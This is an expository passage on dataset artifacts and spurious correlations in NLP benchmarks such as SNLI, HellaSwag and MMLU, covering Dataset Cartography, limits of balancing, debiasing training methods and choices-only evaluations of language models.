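AFLite keeps whatever the classifier gets wrong, including examples with wrong labels. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, separate difficult examples from probable errors by recording how a model's predictions change during training. After each of E passes through the data, they note the probability pₑ that the model gives to an example's correct label. They then compute two values for the example:

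confidence μ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ

variability σ = √( (1/E) Σₑ (pₑ − μ)² )

These are the mean and the standard deviation of the probabilities. The table shows three invented examples.

| Probability of the correct label after passes 1 to 4 | Confidence | Variability | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | Easy to learn |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.30 | Ambiguous |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Hard to learn |

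Most SNLI examples are easy to learn, but many of the hard ones have wrong labels. A simple classifier based on confidence flagged about 15,000 of 500,000 examples as probable errors. When two of the researchers relabelled a sample, they found that 76% of the flagged examples were wrong or unclear, compared with 4% of the others. If all the real errors among the flagged examples survived AFLite's strict filter, they would make up roughly a tenth of the 92,000 examples it kept, which could explain part of the drop in human accuracy.

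Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the most ambiguous third of each dataset. For SNLI, the resulting model scored 92.2% on the ordinary test set, compared with 92.0% for a model trained on the full data and 91.3% for one trained on a random third. On a separate diagnostic test, the three models scored 63.5%, 61.8% and 60.4%, respectively. The gains are small, and the method saves no computation, because finding the ambiguous examples requires first training a model on the full dataset.

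Stricter filtering hurt performance on WinoGrande, where a model trained on only the most ambiguous 17% of the data did no better than chance. Replacing a tenth of those examples with easy ones let the model learn, so a repair that removes every easy example may leave too little to learn from.

Gardner and colleagues applied their z-test for word-label links to the ambiguous examples to check whether they contain fewer artifacts. They balanced the labels and drew a random SNLI sample of the same size for comparison, since larger datasets produce more significant words. The ambiguous examples had far fewer significant words than the random sample, both among common words with a slight skew and among extreme cases. This is good evidence that filtering weakens word-level artifacts that no one has listed. But if nearly all uses of a word such as "nobody" are in contradictions, filtering may remove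 most examples that contain it. The word then passes the test because it is rare, and the model has little chance to learn what it means.

### Too little balancing and too much

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that no amount of balancing can solve the problem completely. Their example is a training set of four phrases for classifying sentiment:

| Training phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
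| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can learn what the words mean, but it can also memorise the four word pairs. A model that has memorised "very good" as positive will get "not very good" wrong, and it can only guess at "good" alone, which matches none of the pairs. The pairs are therefore shortcuts too, and they depend on the kind of two-word interaction for which LIME scores both words zero.

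The next step is to balance the pairs as well, for example by adding "very good" with a negative label and "very bad" with a positive one. Every phrase then appears with both labels, which leaves a model nothing to learn. A whole text is also a combination of words, so balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text removes all information about the labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing removes every spurious correlation and keeps enough to learn from.

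They accept that partial balancing can still improve generalisation. Their argument is also about what a model could memorise, but with hundreds of thousands of varied texts, learning what "not" does may be easier than memorising every pair.

The evidence from practice is a list of filtered benchmarks that larger models solved within a year or two. Scores are F1 for DROP and accuracy for the other benchmarks.

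| Benchmark | First baseline | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| SWAG | 59 | 86 |
| HellaSwag | 47 | 93 |
| ReCoRD | 47 | 94 |
| DROP | 47 | 88 |
| αNLI | 69 | 92 |
| WinoGrande | 79 | 90 |

They describe this as an arms race in which dataset builders filter more aggressively and larger models find subtler clues. The scores alone cannot show that the models found subtler clues, because the later models may also have understood language better.

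Newer work on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, supports their explanation for that benchmark. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) removed the passage or replaced it with "Lorem ipsum" filler, and about 68% of models' predictions stayed the same. Without the passage, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters still chose the right ending 70% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The original GPT wrote the wrong endings, which now look clumsy even though the builders filtered them against the models of 2019. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash as an annotator, Chizhov and colleagues found implausible wrong endings in 85% of the questions. Developers still report HellaSwag scores for new models, including OLMo 3.

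An attempt to repair HellaSwag also failed a stricter test. Chizhov and colleagues selected a cleaner subset, GoldenSwag, on which models did worse without the passage, but those models had not been trained to use the clues in the endings. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on the endings alone, and it reached 87% on HellaSwag and 93% on GoldenSwag.

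### Which correlations are spurious

Before balancing a dataset, its builders have to decide which correlations a model should not learn. Gardner and colleagues count every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, because context can reverse what any word suggests. They accept that the word "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants to classify real film reviews, but their standard is meant for testing whether a machine understands language.

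Schwartz and Stanovsky reply that understanding language requires default assumptions, since people leave most of the context unsaid. When they wrote in 2022, the sensible answer to "Who is the president of the U.S.?" was Joe Biden, but it would be Donald Trump in a 2019 context and Josiah Bartlet in the first season of *The West Wing*. People are also usually, but not always, happy to receive a gift. A dataset that balanced out such facts would keep models from learning them.

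They want to keep the defaults and add more negation, sarcasm and metaphor to the training data, so that models learn when a default does not apply. They also want models to be able to decline to answer. They gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier a sentence in which the writer says, "to my great surprise", that a film was different than expected. The sentence does not reveal whether the surprise was pleasant, but the classifier was 99.99% sure that it was positive. Three gradient-based highlighting methods all put "great" or "surprise" among the three most influential words. One sentence does not show how common the problem is, but balancing "great" would not teach a model to recognise that information is missing.

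They make an exception for social bias. If a dataset links professions to gender, they do not want a model to use that link as a default, even if it reflects real statistics, because doing so can cause harm in areas such as lending.

In *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), Eisenstein uses invented restaurant reviews to show that word counts cannot settle the question. Suppose there are equally many positive and negative sentences, half about pizza and half about sushi, and the reviewers tend to prefer pizza. The share of positive sentences among those about pizza is

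(1 + α) / 2

where α measures the preference. With α = 0.4, the share is 70%, so "pizza" predicts a positive label. Yet replacing "pizza" with another food leaves the label unchanged, and other reviewers might prefer sushi. This is an artifact that builders should remove.

"Delicious" also predicts a positive label, but for a different reason. Suppose 90% of the positive sentences praise the food directly and 10% negate a criticism ("wasn't disappointing"), while 80% of the negative ones criticise it and 20% negate praise ("wasn't delicious"). Then 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) = 82% of the sentences with words of praise are positive, even if the reviewers are unbiased. To balance all the words, half of the sentences with each label would need a negation, which no natural collection of reviews would have. Even then, the label would depend on "delicious", since changing it to "disappointing" would reverse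 the meaning.

Eisenstein recommends focusing on words that predict the label even though changing them would not change the label. Finding these words requires knowledge of the task, for example that actors' names should not determine whether a film review is positive.

The rule does not help with "nobody" in SNLI, and Eisenstein acknowledges that neither criterion can single out negation words. Joshi and colleagues argue that the more common kind of spurious feature in language tasks is a word like these, on which the label partly depends. Balancing a dataset for a word like "nobody" should therefore leave a realistic share of contradictions among the examples that contain it, which may well be above one third.

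### Training methods that resist artifacts

Another option is to leave the data alone and change how the model learns from it. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, start from the idea that a model cannot ignore the premise if its task is to predict the premise. By Bayes' rule,

p(premise | hypothesis, label) = p(label | premise, hypothesis) · p(premise | hypothesis) / p(label | hypothesis)

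The denominator is large when the hypothesis alone gives away the label, so the model gets less credit for those examples. Predicting whole sentences is too hard, but if p(premise | hypothesis) is treated as constant, the model can instead maximise

log p(label | premise, hypothesis) − α · log p(label | hypothesis)

where α sets the strength of the correction. Their first method estimates the second term with a hypothesis-only classifier that shares the main model's representation of the hypothesis. The classifier learns to predict the label from this representation, while the representation changes to make that harder. Their second method replaces some premises with random ones and trains the model not to predict the original label from these pairs.

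Belinkov and colleagues trained an older model, InferSent, on SNLI and tested it on 12 other NLI test sets.

| | Hypothesis-only classifier | Random premises |
|---|---|---|
| Test sets with higher accuracy | 9 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Largest gain (points) | 6.5 | 31.1 |
| Average loss on SNLI (points) | 1.1 | 11.2 |
| Change on SNLI-hard (points) | −1.8 | −12.4 |

The first method is safer, but most of its gains were below 2 points. The second method's largest gain was on SICK, where the ordinary model got only 25.6% right. Both methods had an advantage over the ordinary model because Belinkov and colleagues chose the settings separately for each test set, using labelled examples from the same source. Someone who doesn't know where the model will be used can't do this.

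The result on SNLI-hard is the most disappointing. SNLI-hard contains the SNLI test examples that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, so a model that had stopped using clues in the hypothesis alone should have improved there. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that SNLI-hard may still contain artifacts. They also warn that it is difficult to completely remove such information from a model's representations.

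Other methods first train a simple model on known clues and then train the main model on what the simple one cannot predict, or combine the two during training. Le Bras and colleagues object that these methods only address artifacts that are already known. Gardner and colleagues point to later work that avoids this limitation by training a weak model alongside a strong one, so that the weak model learns the easy patterns. This approach shares a weakness with AFLite, because some easy patterns are legitimate.

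### Tests with the question removed

Many current language models answer from a prompt without training on the dataset, so they have less opportunity to learn its clues. Schwartz and Stanovsky recommended this approach for that reason, but warned that models may pick up other spurious correlations in pretraining. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer choices without the question, which is the multiple-choice version of a hypothesis-only test. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a school science test.

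Chandak and colleagues again trained Qwen3-4B without the questions to measure how much a model can learn from the choices alone. Several of these benchmarks were meant to improve on earlier ones.

| Benchmark | How the builders made it | Chance (%) | Accuracy from the choices alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Includes questions from human exams | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro | Added wrong answers written by GPT-4 Turbo to MMLU | 10 | 41 |
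| SuperGPQA | Expanded the GPQA benchmark with help from language models | 10 | 34 |
| TruthfulQA v2 | Cut the choices to two, because picking the odd one out had worked on the first version | 50 | 83 |

MMLU-Pro has more choices than MMLU, which should make guessing harder, but the added answers gave the classifier new clues. TruthfulQA v2 removed one known shortcut but left others. Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro with training and 23% when Chandak and colleagues only prompted it, so prompting reduces the use of such clues but doesn't eliminate it.

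Balepur and colleagues argue that these scores do not always indicate a flaw. They read 180 of the explanations that three models wrote while answering without the question. Sometimes the models used shallow clues. For example, one chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to guess the question. When they guessed a question on ARC, the guess matched the real one 83% of the time if their answer was right and 9% of the time if it was wrong.

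A model may reconstruct a hidden question by inferring it from the answer choices, which is a real skill, or by remembering it from training. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve current models on four medical benchmarks, and the strongest could reconstruct about 25% of the hidden questions from the choices. Balepur and colleagues found no word-for-word matches, which is evidence against simple copying, but they can't rule out leakage. Testing models on questions written after their training would better separate inference from memory. The models' written explanations are only indirect evidence of how they reached their answers.

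They can still help repair individual questions. One ARC question asks what would best demonstrate a reaction that releases heat, with a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle as choices. Given only the choices, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine because it was the only item not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model again picked what it saw as the odd one out, the glass bottle, but this was no longer the correct answer.

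Models can use the answer choices even when they also have the question. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Large models did much better when they could reason after seeing the choices than when they had to write their own answers. When they could reason only before seeing the choices, their multiple-choice scores were a good guide to how well they did when writing their own answers.

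Chandak and colleagues therefore recommend withholding the choices and having a second model compare the written answer with the correct one. On a set of mathematics problems, even a matching model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 for agreement with a rule-based checker, where 1 is perfect agreement, while multiple-choice grading scored 0.26. Removing the choices can also widen the gap between smaller and larger models, which grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points in *From Small to Large*. This remedy does not work for NLI, because the three labels are the same for every example and the clues are in the hypothesis, which the model has to read.
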